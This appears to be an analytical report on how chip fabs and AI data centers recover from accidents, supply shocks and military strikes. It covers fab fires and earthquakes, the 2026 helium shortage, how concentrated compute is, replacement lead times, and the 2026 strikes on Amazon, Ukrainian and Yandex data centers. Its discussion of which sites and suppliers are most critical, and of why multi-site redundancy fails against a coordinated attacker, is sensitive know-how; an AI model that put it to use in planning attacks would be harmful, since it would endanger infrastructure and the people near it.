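| Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, power cut, 2019 | Mostly interruption | About 45 days of Western Digital's supply | Up to $339 million for Western Digital | 46 days for nearly all lines |
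| Samsung, shutdown, 2021 | Interruption | 71,000 wafers affected | $270–360 million | 43 days to reach 90% |
| Renesas, fire, 2021 | Damage | About 53 days of capacity (estimate) | – | 97 days |
| AKM, fire, 2020 | Close to destruction | All production at the fab | – | Clearing debris after nearly 6 months |

### Why TSMC recovered in days and Renesas in months

An earthquake that shook all of TSMC's fabs did less harm than a fire in one part of one building at Renesas's Naka factory, mainly because TSMC's machines survived. Engineers can recalibrate a machine in hours or days, but someone has to build, ship and install a new one, and a single missing type of tool can hold up the whole line. Renesas had also shut down the Naka factory after a magnitude 7.3 earthquake on February 13, 2021, according to KED Global, and it was making wafers again before the fire broke out 34 days later.

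TSMC's machines survived partly because the company had prepared. Chen and Lin reported that its newer fabs recovered more than 80 percent of their tools within 10 hours, compared with more than 70 percent across the company. This may be because newer buildings protect their contents better, though newer tools may also be easier to restart.

TSMC was also fortunate that the 2024 earthquake was centered off Taiwan's east coast, because its fabs are in the west. According to Wccftech, the fabs at Hsinchu had the strongest shaking, which reached level 5 on a local scale that runs up to 7. Toshiba reports much worse damage at a fab in northern Japan, where the shaking reached "lower 6" on Japan's similar scale. Ceilings and walls collapsed, exhaust ducts broke, and quartz parts in the furnaces shattered. The shaking also damaged the positioning unit of a lithography machine. Toshiba gave up on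 repairing an older production line and concentrated on the rest. TSMC's record is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared fab can withstand moderate shaking, but weaker evidence of how the same fab would fare closer to a large earthquake.

The chipmaking process remains fragile despite preparation. TSMC had to scrap wafers after both earthquakes, even though it was ready for them and its power stayed on. The machines are sturdier than the process, and owners can do a lot to protect them against a danger they expect. But measures against one danger may do little against another, as bolting a machine to the floor protects it in an earthquake but not in a fire.

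### The helium shortage of 2026

A fab can also stop because it runs out of something it buys. The Gulf war of 2026 raised the possibility that fabs would run out of helium, which they use to carry heat away from wafers, among other things. Helium has no affordable substitute. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Helium is a by-product of natural gas, so a few gas producers supply most of it. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

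Iranian drone attacks led Qatar's state gas company to halt production on March 2, Fortune (2026) reported. More strikes in mid-March damaged the gas facilities so badly that the company expected repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global. The damage cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 percent, but the immediate loss was much larger because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium. In April, Russia restricted its own helium exports to protect its domestic supply, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). About 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still cut off in November, according to Marketplace.

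Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Industry executives said that by late March the helium shortage had begun to affect some production in technology supply chains (Baptista, 2026, *Helium shortage has started impacting tech supply chains, execs say*).

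But the large chipmakers kept their fabs running. In April, TSMC told investors to expect higher gas prices but no near-term effect on operations (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, 2026). The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point. Wang reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption by the end of July (*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, 2026).

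TSMC's sales support the same conclusion. In July, TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Actual revenue was $46.72 billion (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure, since higher prices can hide a fall in output, and TSMC had 87 days of inventory in July. But the quarter ended almost seven months after Qatar stopped producing, and a serious shortage would probably have reduced revenue by then.

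Some smaller firms were less able to absorb a cut in helium supplies. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations. Even so, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

Chipmakers got through the shortage by using stocks, finding new suppliers and recycling helium. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* mentions large storage caverns and supplies kept at the fabs. The United States sold its public helium reserve to a private company in 2024 but remained the world's largest producer. By mid-July it had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Chip companies could probably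 also outbid most other users, because helium is such a small part of a chip's cost.

Recycling makes a stock of helium last longer. Hutcheson says TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses on site. A fab that recovers 80 percent has to replace only a fifth of its helium, so a stock equal to one month's use lasts five months, or ten months at 90 percent recovery.

The war cut off much of the world's helium but had little effect on chip output. This is encouraging for other supplies that a fab can store and buy from several countries. Electricity is different because fabs can't store months' worth of it. Taiwan's power stations depend heavily on imported natural gas, and in April TSMC said the government had secured enough through at least May and was working on getting more. A prolonged gas shortage might have hurt the fabs more than the loss of Qatar's helium did.

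### Why an attack could be different

Accidents give a fair idea of how long it takes to clean, recalibrate and restart a fab, but they are less useful for predicting how long one would be down after an attack.

Samsung knew about its blackout in advance, and TSMC had spent 25 years preparing for the next big earthquake. An attacker probably wouldn't give a fab time to empty its machines, and could cause kinds of damage that its designers hadn't planned for.

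The companies hit by these accidents could also rely on the rest of the industry, which was still working. Renesas had to replace 23 machines when chipmakers everywhere were buying tools in 2021, but it was not competing with other burned fabs. AKM could ask Renesas for capacity. If a war damaged several fabs at once, their owners would all need the same few toolmakers, and there might be no intact fab with spare capacity. The attacker could also strike again during repairs, which the owners of Russian chip plants hit by missiles have had to consider.

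An attack would not necessarily be worse than a bad accident. A missile that hits an office or a warehouse may leave the clean room intact, and few explosions would harm a fab as much as a fire that burns for three days. A government that badly needed chips might also cut short investigations like the one in Nobeoka and accept more faulty chips to restart production sooner.

The biggest gap in the accident record is how long the most advanced fabs would take to recover from losing their EUV lithography machines. The fabs that burned made chips for cars and audio equipment, which don't require EUV, and TSMC's EUV machines were undamaged in the 2024 earthquake.

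## How concentrated computing power is, and how long it takes to replace

Order books and building records give a fair idea of how long an advanced fab would wait for new EUV machines, and how long the owner of a ruined data center would wait for new chips. No accident has yet shown the actual wait for a fab. The wait matters more to everyone else when the site has a larger share of the world's compute. Even the largest data center has only a few percent, but chipmaking is far more concentrated.

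### How much compute one site holds

Accelerators vary widely in performance, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a GPU released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

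By this measure the largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The five largest have about 4.4 million between them. Working out their shares takes an estimate of the world total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 and assumes that chips start work three months after the sale. World capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held, the chips running at the end of November 2026 were those sold by the end of August, eight months into the year:

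20.2 million × 2.6^(8/12) ≈ 38 million H100-equivalents

Colossus 2 would then hold about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, and the five largest sites about 11 percent. Both the site figures and the world total are uncertain, so the largest site's share could easily be 2 or 4 percent. The rest is spread widely. In September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world total, so more than half was at sites it had not cataloged.

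A data center's power is only a rough guide to its compute. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power but about a quarter less compute than Colossus 2, probably because Amazon's Trainium chips do fewer calculations per watt. The difference in compute per watt is larger in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. That is 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute and about 40 percent of its compute per megawatt.

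The largest site's share of the world's compute has been rising slowly, though this may not continue. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the world total. It expects the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, a little more than twice today's record. At the current pace, the world's compute would roughly quadruple by then, so Fairwater would need more efficient chips to match the share of today's largest site.

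### Countries and companies

Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

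Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most. But these companies rent much of it out and use much of the rest for things like search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

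If a company uses an eighth of the world's compute, losing a site that holds 3 percent of the world's compute would remove about a quarter of the company's capacity. It could in principle rent a replacement, since most of the world's accelerators are doing other work, but their current users would have to give them up. When Google lost one availability zone in London, some of its customers found no spare capacity.

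### The few companies that make the chips

Analysts estimate that TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. Epoch AI uses their figure but allows for a range of 85 to 95 percent, because it may include a slightly older generation of chips. Most of this advanced capacity is in Taiwan, though TSMC is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC buys its EUV machines from ASML, which has no competitor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

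Accelerators also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and other products took most of the remaining wafers. So packaging and memory limited the number of accelerators more than the fabs' capacity to make processors did.

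### How long replacements take

ASML needs about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine and wants to cut this to 15 or 16 (The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*). But a company at the back of the queue could wait more than two years for one. ASML planned to ship only around 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 (Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). In October it said that even its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Niederste-Berg's *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* reported that ASML had sold all its EUV capacity through 2028, and Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reported that customers were trying to secure orders for 2030.

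A damaged fab might not have to go to the back of ASML's queue for replacement machines. Governments could press ASML to supply it first, or other chipmakers could give up their places. Even then, a hypothetical fab that lost 20 machines would need nearly a third of ASML's output for the year. Engineers would also have to install and calibrate the machines, which weigh about 165 tons each.

Accelerators take four to six months to make, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*. Installing them after delivery can take weeks or months more, and Epoch AI allowed three months to fit the servers into one of the Horinger buildings. Buyers also have to compete for limited supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said AI companies were short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

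Large transformers take even longer to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in mid-2025. The wait for a large diesel generator was commonly one to two years at that time. Both figures may have changed since.

| Item or site | Time to make or build | Likely wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4–6 months | Longer, because demand exceeds supply |
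| Diesel generators | – | Roughly 1–2 years (2025) |
| Large transformers | – | About 2.5 years (2025) |
| EUV machines | About 5 months | More than 2 years without priority |
| AI data center | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | – |
| Fab | 3–5 years | – |

The range for data centers comes from Epoch AI, as quoted in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Companies can finish a data center in less time than they would wait for a transformer because they order transformers long before they start building, buy from someone else's order or make their own power on site. The owner of a ruined transformer has not ordered its replacement in advance. A company with several sites under construction could use a transformer meant for one of them, but that site would then open later.

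How long recovery takes therefore depends on which of the lost items takes longest to replace. If a data center loses its computers but keeps its building and power supply, it has to wait for new accelerators, and might be running again within a year if suppliers give it priority. If it loses its main transformers and has no spare, it has to wait for new ones even if every chip is intact. If the whole site is destroyed, rebuilding takes about two years, or longer if the power equipment is late. In a fab, the EUV machines would probably take longest to replace if the building survived. If the building were destroyed, construction could take so long that new EUV machines might arrive before the clean room was ready.

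A rebuilt data center would be more efficient than the one it replaced, because leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. An owner who replaced two-year-old chips with new ones could get nearly twice the compute from the same power. By the definition of repair time used here, the site would count as recovered once it was about half full of new chips.

### What a loss costs when the stock is growing

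For the world as a whole, the important comparison is between the computing power of the accelerators already running and that of the new ones being added. If capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60 percent of the compute running at the end of that year was added during it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, nearly twice that of Colossus 2.

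Suppose the stock doubles every D months and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. The world is left with as much compute as it had at some earlier date. The setback is the time since that date:

setback = D × log2(1 / (1 − f))

Sales of AI compute have doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at that rate, losing half of it is a setback of nine months, because the stock was half as large nine months earlier. Losing 10 percent is a setback of about 1.4 months, and losing 90 percent is a setback of 30 months. Losing a site with 3 percent of the world's AI compute is a setback of 12 days.

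This formula assumes that the chip plants survive and that the stock grows as fast as sales. The second assumption fits recent data well, since sales grew about 2.5-fold a year and the stock 2.6-fold.

But the formula gives the setback on the day of the attack, and it shrinks afterward. If the fabs keep to their schedule, they deliver as many new chips as they would have without the attack. Over the next nine months, those chips would add as much compute as the entire stock had before it. The time needed to regain the old level is therefore:

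time to regain the old level = D × log2(1 + f)

Even if every accelerator in the world were destroyed, this would be only nine months.

| Share of stock destroyed | Setback at first | Time to regain the old level | Setback nine months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8.3 months | 7.8 months |

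The last column compares the stock with what it would have been without the attack. Nine months after losing 90 percent of its compute, the world would have slightly more than it had the day before the attack. Without the attack, it would have had about that much nearly eight months sooner.

These recovery times are probably too optimistic for very large losses, because they hold only if data centers are ready for the new chips. Companies are already building data centers for the chips they expect to buy, so replacing a moderate loss requires no extra buildings. But an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the stock would probably hit many construction sites too, and the new chips might then sit in warehouses until builders finished replacement data centers.

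Growth could also slow. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Advanced packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, but the industry estimates Epoch AI uses imply growth of only about 40 percent in 2026. More powerful chips can make up for some of the slower growth in packaging. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, losing half the stock would set it back 18 months, and regaining the old level would take about 10.5 months.

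Replacement time also varies widely between countries. China would find it much harder to replace losses than the United States would, because American export controls limit what it can buy and its own production is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The world might replace a loss of 10 percent of its computing power in six weeks, but China might take far longer to replace the same share of its own.

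### If the fabs were lost and the data centers survived

If the fabs were lost, the stock of computing power would still grow for a while, because chips that had already left the fabs would be on their way to customers. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about 10 weeks after its processor wafer is finished and starts operating three months after that. If the packaging plants survived, the stock would grow for about five months, to nearly one and a half times its present size. It would then shrink as accelerators broke down.

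The best-known public figures on how often accelerators fail come from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. If each interruption meant the loss of one GPU, the annual failure rate would be:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × (365 / 54) ≈ 9 percent

This is probably too high as a rate of permanent loss, since technicians can often repair or restart a GPU that has crashed. But the GPUs were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often. At 9 percent a year, half the stock would be lost in a little more than seven years. At 3 percent that would take about 23 years, and at 18 percent about three and a half.

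AI companies normally replace accelerators much sooner than that. Epoch AI found that leading chips helped train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after their release. Companies then switched to newer chips because they did more calculations per dollar, not because the old ones had worn out. If there were no newer chips to buy, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running, perhaps at lower power to make them last.

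With a failure rate of 9 percent, the world would still have slightly more compute three years after losing its fabs than it has today, but only about 7 percent of what it would have had if the stock had kept doubling every nine months. For about the first eight months, losing the fabs would do less harm than losing half the data centers, and after that it would do more.

Some fabs might survive. At the current pace, new chips add about 92 percent to the stock each year. If a tenth of that production survived, it would roughly replace the accelerators that failed. The industry might do better than that, because AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. If the fabs outside TSMC stopped making other products, they could in principle make most of the processors that AI companies needed that year. But designers would first have to adapt their chips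 to another company's process, and somebody would have to replace the packaging that TSMC now does.

How long it would take to replace TSMC is very uncertain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world output of microprocessors would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months looks too short for replacing TSMC's volume, even if a rival could match its technology by then, because new fabs take years to build and ASML's order book is full. Fifteen years seems too long if ASML and the other toolmakers survived, because people would be rebuilding an industry they already knew how to run. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a crisis exercise in which American officials and companies found no good short-term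 options for dealing with a loss of Taiwan's chips.

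## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

Armed forces attacked commercial data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran hit Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf in March and April. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in late September, and in October Ukraine hit three of the six large data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. These attacks are the best evidence so far of how data centers recover from deliberate damage.

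Nearly all the information about the damage comes from the owners, who want to reassure their customers, or from governments at war. Reports about services are more reliable than reports about hardware, because outsiders can easily check whether a taxi app works but can't count the burned servers in a closed building.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon told customers that the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and that firefighting had caused water damage in some places, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

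That combination is slow to repair, and by May Amazon's estimate of the time it needed had grown from hours to months.

Amazon urged customers to move their data to cloud regions (groups of availability zones in one part of the world) outside the Gulf, and to use any remote backups they had. Most had moved by September. They regained service once they had set up their systems elsewhere, and did not have to wait for repairs in the Gulf.

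On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore some of its Gulf customers' data. *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from the independent Russian news site Meduza, summarizes Amazon's notice. Customers had permanently lost the data in one of the three UAE zones and in every zone in Bahrain. Amazon was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones.

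Bahrain did worse than the UAE, even though the March 1 strikes damaged only one site in Bahrain and hit two in the UAE. The most likely explanation is that Iranian drones struck Amazon's Bahrain data centers again in April.

Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone). Cloud companies build the zones of a region far enough apart that a fire or flood is unlikely to reach two of them, but close enough that data can travel between them almost instantly, so customers can keep identical copies in two or three zones. But an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach the others. In Bahrain, a customer with a copy in every zone but none outside the country would have lost as much as a customer with a single copy.

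Tangermann, citing a Reuters story that relied on unnamed sources, reported that in September the UAE was revising its plans for AI data centers because of the Iranian attacks. The Gulf states had been among the most popular places for large new AI sites because of their cheap energy and government money.

### Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine

The Ukrainian data centers that Russia attacked in September were much smaller than Amazon's, and at least two were in ordinary office buildings in Kyiv. On September 25, a strike damaged a data center belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup. The company said all its services kept running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

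A day later, Russian forces hit a data center belonging to another company, Cosmonova. It had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. The strikes on data centers also left some Kyiv residents without internet access. On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed another Ukrainian data center.

The strike on Datagroup damaged equipment without interrupting service, and customers may not have noticed it. Cosmonova's building may have been hit harder, so the difference in outcome doesn't prove that Datagroup was better prepared. Backup sites would have helped in either case. They matter most when a missile destroys the site, because then there are no machines to restart and no disks to recover.

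The total number of data centers Russia hit is unclear. On September 28, a drone struck an office building in Dnipro, and the regional government reported casualties without naming the companies inside. The same day, a strike in Kyiv set fire to a National Academy of Sciences building near an office of the telecommunications company Ukrtelecom. The city's mayor said the strike killed one person and injured three. Neither strike is clear evidence of an attack on a data center, but both show the danger to other people when computers share a city block with offices.

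Russia's Defense Ministry said it was attacking data centers because they process and transmit intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. The ministry undercut this claim a day later by posting a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". Military and civilian users can share the same servers, so the claim could be true of some sites. But the strikes also took television channels off the air and cut off private internet users.

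Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that all infrastructure would remain at risk until the war ended and that the government had to plan for the worst case. Less than two weeks later, Ukraine was attacking Russian data centers. Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation for the Russian strikes, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

### Three strikes on Yandex in four days

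Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8, one in Kaluga on October 9, and one near Vladimir on October 11. Yandex said that Sasovo had "completely halted" and that part of the infrastructure in Kaluga was "disabled". It later said that the Vladimir site was entirely offline. Benson reproduces a photograph posted on Telegram that shows smoke rising from the Sasovo site.

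After the Sasovo strike, Yandex was still assessing the damage and did not rule out losing the equipment there, Черкесова reported in *«Яндекс» не исключил потерю оборудования дата-центра в Сасово*. A month later the company acknowledged critical damage to equipment. The strikes therefore caused at least damage, the middle grade of loss, but it is unclear how close any of the three sites came to destruction.

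The strikes immediately disrupted daily life. Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine, as well as taxi, delivery, payment and email services and a voice assistant. People could not order a taxi, pay or check their email. Many other companies rent computers and storage from Yandex Cloud, so the strikes also disrupted banks, shops, online marketplaces and news sites, according to Meduza. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean the company had run out of spare capacity.

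Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors. On October 11 it also changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as force majeure, for which it accepts no liability. Customers therefore had to pay for both the backup capacity and any losses at Yandex.

Besides Yandex, Ukraine attacked sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and to the social network VKontakte. Oraz Durdyev, the head of a Russian industry association, called the attacks on Yandex and Sberbank unprecedented. In *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные*, a report by the Russian state media outlet Вести.ru, he said the companies had restored their services quickly because they keep synchronized data in several places. Much more has been published about Yandex's recovery than about Sberbank's or VKontakte's.

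### Why drills for losing one site did not cover losing three

Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data center by regularly shutting down one of its six sites and shifting the work to the other five, according to BBC News Russian, as cited by Meduza. Few companies test their backups so thoroughly. But these drills simulated the loss of one site, as an accident might cause, and Ukraine disabled two sites and part of a third within four days.

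Planning for one loss at a time is sensible against accidents. If each of six sites had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, three or more would fail in the same year about once in 50,000 years. But the failures aren't independent if the same attacker chooses all the targets, because the attacker may choose the second target based on the success of the first strike.

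Spare computing capacity runs out quickly. Suppose the six sites are equally large, and five of them can just carry all the company's work (the real sites differ in size, and Yandex has not published its spare capacity). If the company loses three:

share of normal work it can still do = sites left / sites needed = 3 / 5 = 60 percent

If half of the third site keeps working, the figure is 70 percent. To carry everything on three sites, the company would have to leave half its capacity unused in normal times. That is 100 percent more capacity than the work requires, compared with 20 percent more to survive the loss of one site. Few companies would pay for that much spare capacity unless they expected a war.

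The drills may also have made data seem safer than it was. If a company keeps two copies of each file at different sites, a drill that shuts down one site at a time would always succeed, because at least one copy of every file would survive. The table shows what happens to the files if the company has spread the copies at random and an attacker destroys all the storage at three of six sites.

| Copies, each at a different site | Chance of losing the file after one site is gone | Chance after three sites are gone |
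|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

A company can have copies of its data without having spare computing capacity, and vice versa. The commentator Maxim Gorshenin explained in BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атаки на ЦОДы* (2026) why keeping 10 percent of computing capacity in reserve doesn't guarantee that data will survive.

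The drills were still useful because engineers who have often moved work between sites know which services depend on which, and can move the most important ones first. The South Korean government had no second site ready when its Daejeon data center burned, and most of its systems were still down almost two weeks later.

### How Yandex's services and data came back

Yandex restored its main services in about three weeks, although it had lost the use of more than a third of its large sites. It did this partly by moving key systems to reserve sites that Russia's digital ministry helped it find, according to Черников in *Минцифры помогло Яндексу найти новые площадки после пожаров в ЦОД*.

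Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Three weeks later, the company was still announcing the return of other features on Yandex Disk, its consumer file storage service, such as automatic photo uploads, video playback and folder downloads.

The table lists what Yandex itself reported.

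| Date | Days after the first strike | Yandex's report |
|---|---|---|
| October 11 | 3 | Two sites offline and part of a third disabled |
| October 26 | 18 | Three supercomputers unharmed but not yet back online |
| October 29 | 21 | Key functions of all services restored |
| November 10 | 33 | 97.16% of cloud customers' data accessible, the rest lost |
| November 19 | 42 | 99.55% of the data on Yandex Disk accessible |
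| December 2 | 55 | 99.9% of files on Yandex Disk accessible, none lost |

Yandex blamed the permanent loss of 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data on the damaged equipment and on customers who had no backups on its platform. It said customers who used its backup tools had lost nothing. Based on the company's figures for 2025, the lost data could total roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

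The percentage understates the loss at the damaged sites because it is a share of all the data in Yandex Cloud, including data stored elsewhere. If Yandex had spread its customers' data evenly over six sites, 2.84 percent of the total would be about 17 percent of what one site held. Even so, Yandex probably saved a larger share of its customers' data than Amazon did in Bahrain. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a loss, so the admission is more credible than most statements in the table, although the true figure could be higher.

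Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) quoted Yandex as saying that a Yandex Disk file that wouldn't open was not necessarily lost. Чикало's *Яндекс Диск сохранил все данные в результате сбоя* (2026) covered a statement by the technical director of the division that runs Disk, made at Yandex's own conference on December 2. He said that no data had been lost and that users could reach 99.9 percent of their files. Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at 99.99 percent, which would leave 0.01 percent of files inaccessible rather than 0.1 percent.

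Engineers restored the files on Disk over almost two months. If complete copies had been ready at undamaged sites, they would have finished most of the work much sooner, so they were probably recovering files from disks at the damaged sites or piecing them together from several partial copies. Both methods are slow and require much of the storage equipment to have survived.

After the attacks, Yandex opened new availability zones at undisclosed locations and began applying backup rules by default, according to *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (Tom's Hardware).

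### How long the hardware will take

Nobody outside Yandex knows when the three damaged sites will work normally again. Four days after the first strike, sources in the Russian IT market said that replacing the equipment could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). Their estimate is an expert guess, and they had probably not seen the damage. It cannot be checked yet because the six months would end in mid-April 2027.

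Replacing the damaged equipment may take more than six months. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives six months as the time for deliveries, and Yandex would still have to install and test the equipment. If the strikes ruined large transformers and Yandex had no spares, it could wait years for replacements. Sanctions also limit what a Russian company can buy openly. On the other hand, Yandex could buy used equipment, take machines from less urgent projects, or decide not to restore the old sites.

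Russian market participants expected servers and cloud services to become more expensive, because computing capacity was short and owners would have to pay for protection against further attacks. Yandex's customers were looking for space with the same few competitors at the same time, a problem that NIST's contingency guide warns about.

Yandex withdrew its annual revenue forecast in late October, just as it announced that its main services were back. This suggests the company was unsure how much the recovery would cost or how many customers would leave.

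### Yandex's supercomputers and Russian AI work

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, named Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. On October 26, in its first comment about them since the strikes, the company said all three were unharmed and had new, more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were not yet back online, but Yandex said they would return to its service infrastructure and also continue to train models.

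Reports from that day differ on whether the move was complete. *Все три суперкомпьютера Яндекса уцелели при пожарах в дата-центрах* (Сергеева, 2026) described the company as still moving the machines. The more important disagreement is about damage. The headline of *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the supercomputers as damaged. This contradicts Yandex's announcement from almost three weeks earlier, and may be a simple confusion of the machines with the buildings that housed them. Yandex's version is more plausible, because the company expected to announce the machines' return and would look foolish if they had burned. But no outsider appears to have confirmed it.

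If Yandex is right, the strikes interrupted its AI training but did not destroy the training equipment. The machines were out of use for at least part of October, perhaps longer. Since training can resume from a saved copy, Yandex would mostly have lost the weeks of downtime, plus the time needed to reassemble and test the machines.

AI training may also have had to wait because a company that is short of computers usually restores payments, email and taxi services before it resumes training an unreleased model. Yandex plans to use the supercomputers for its services as well as for training, so they could be back online for some time before researchers regain their full capacity.

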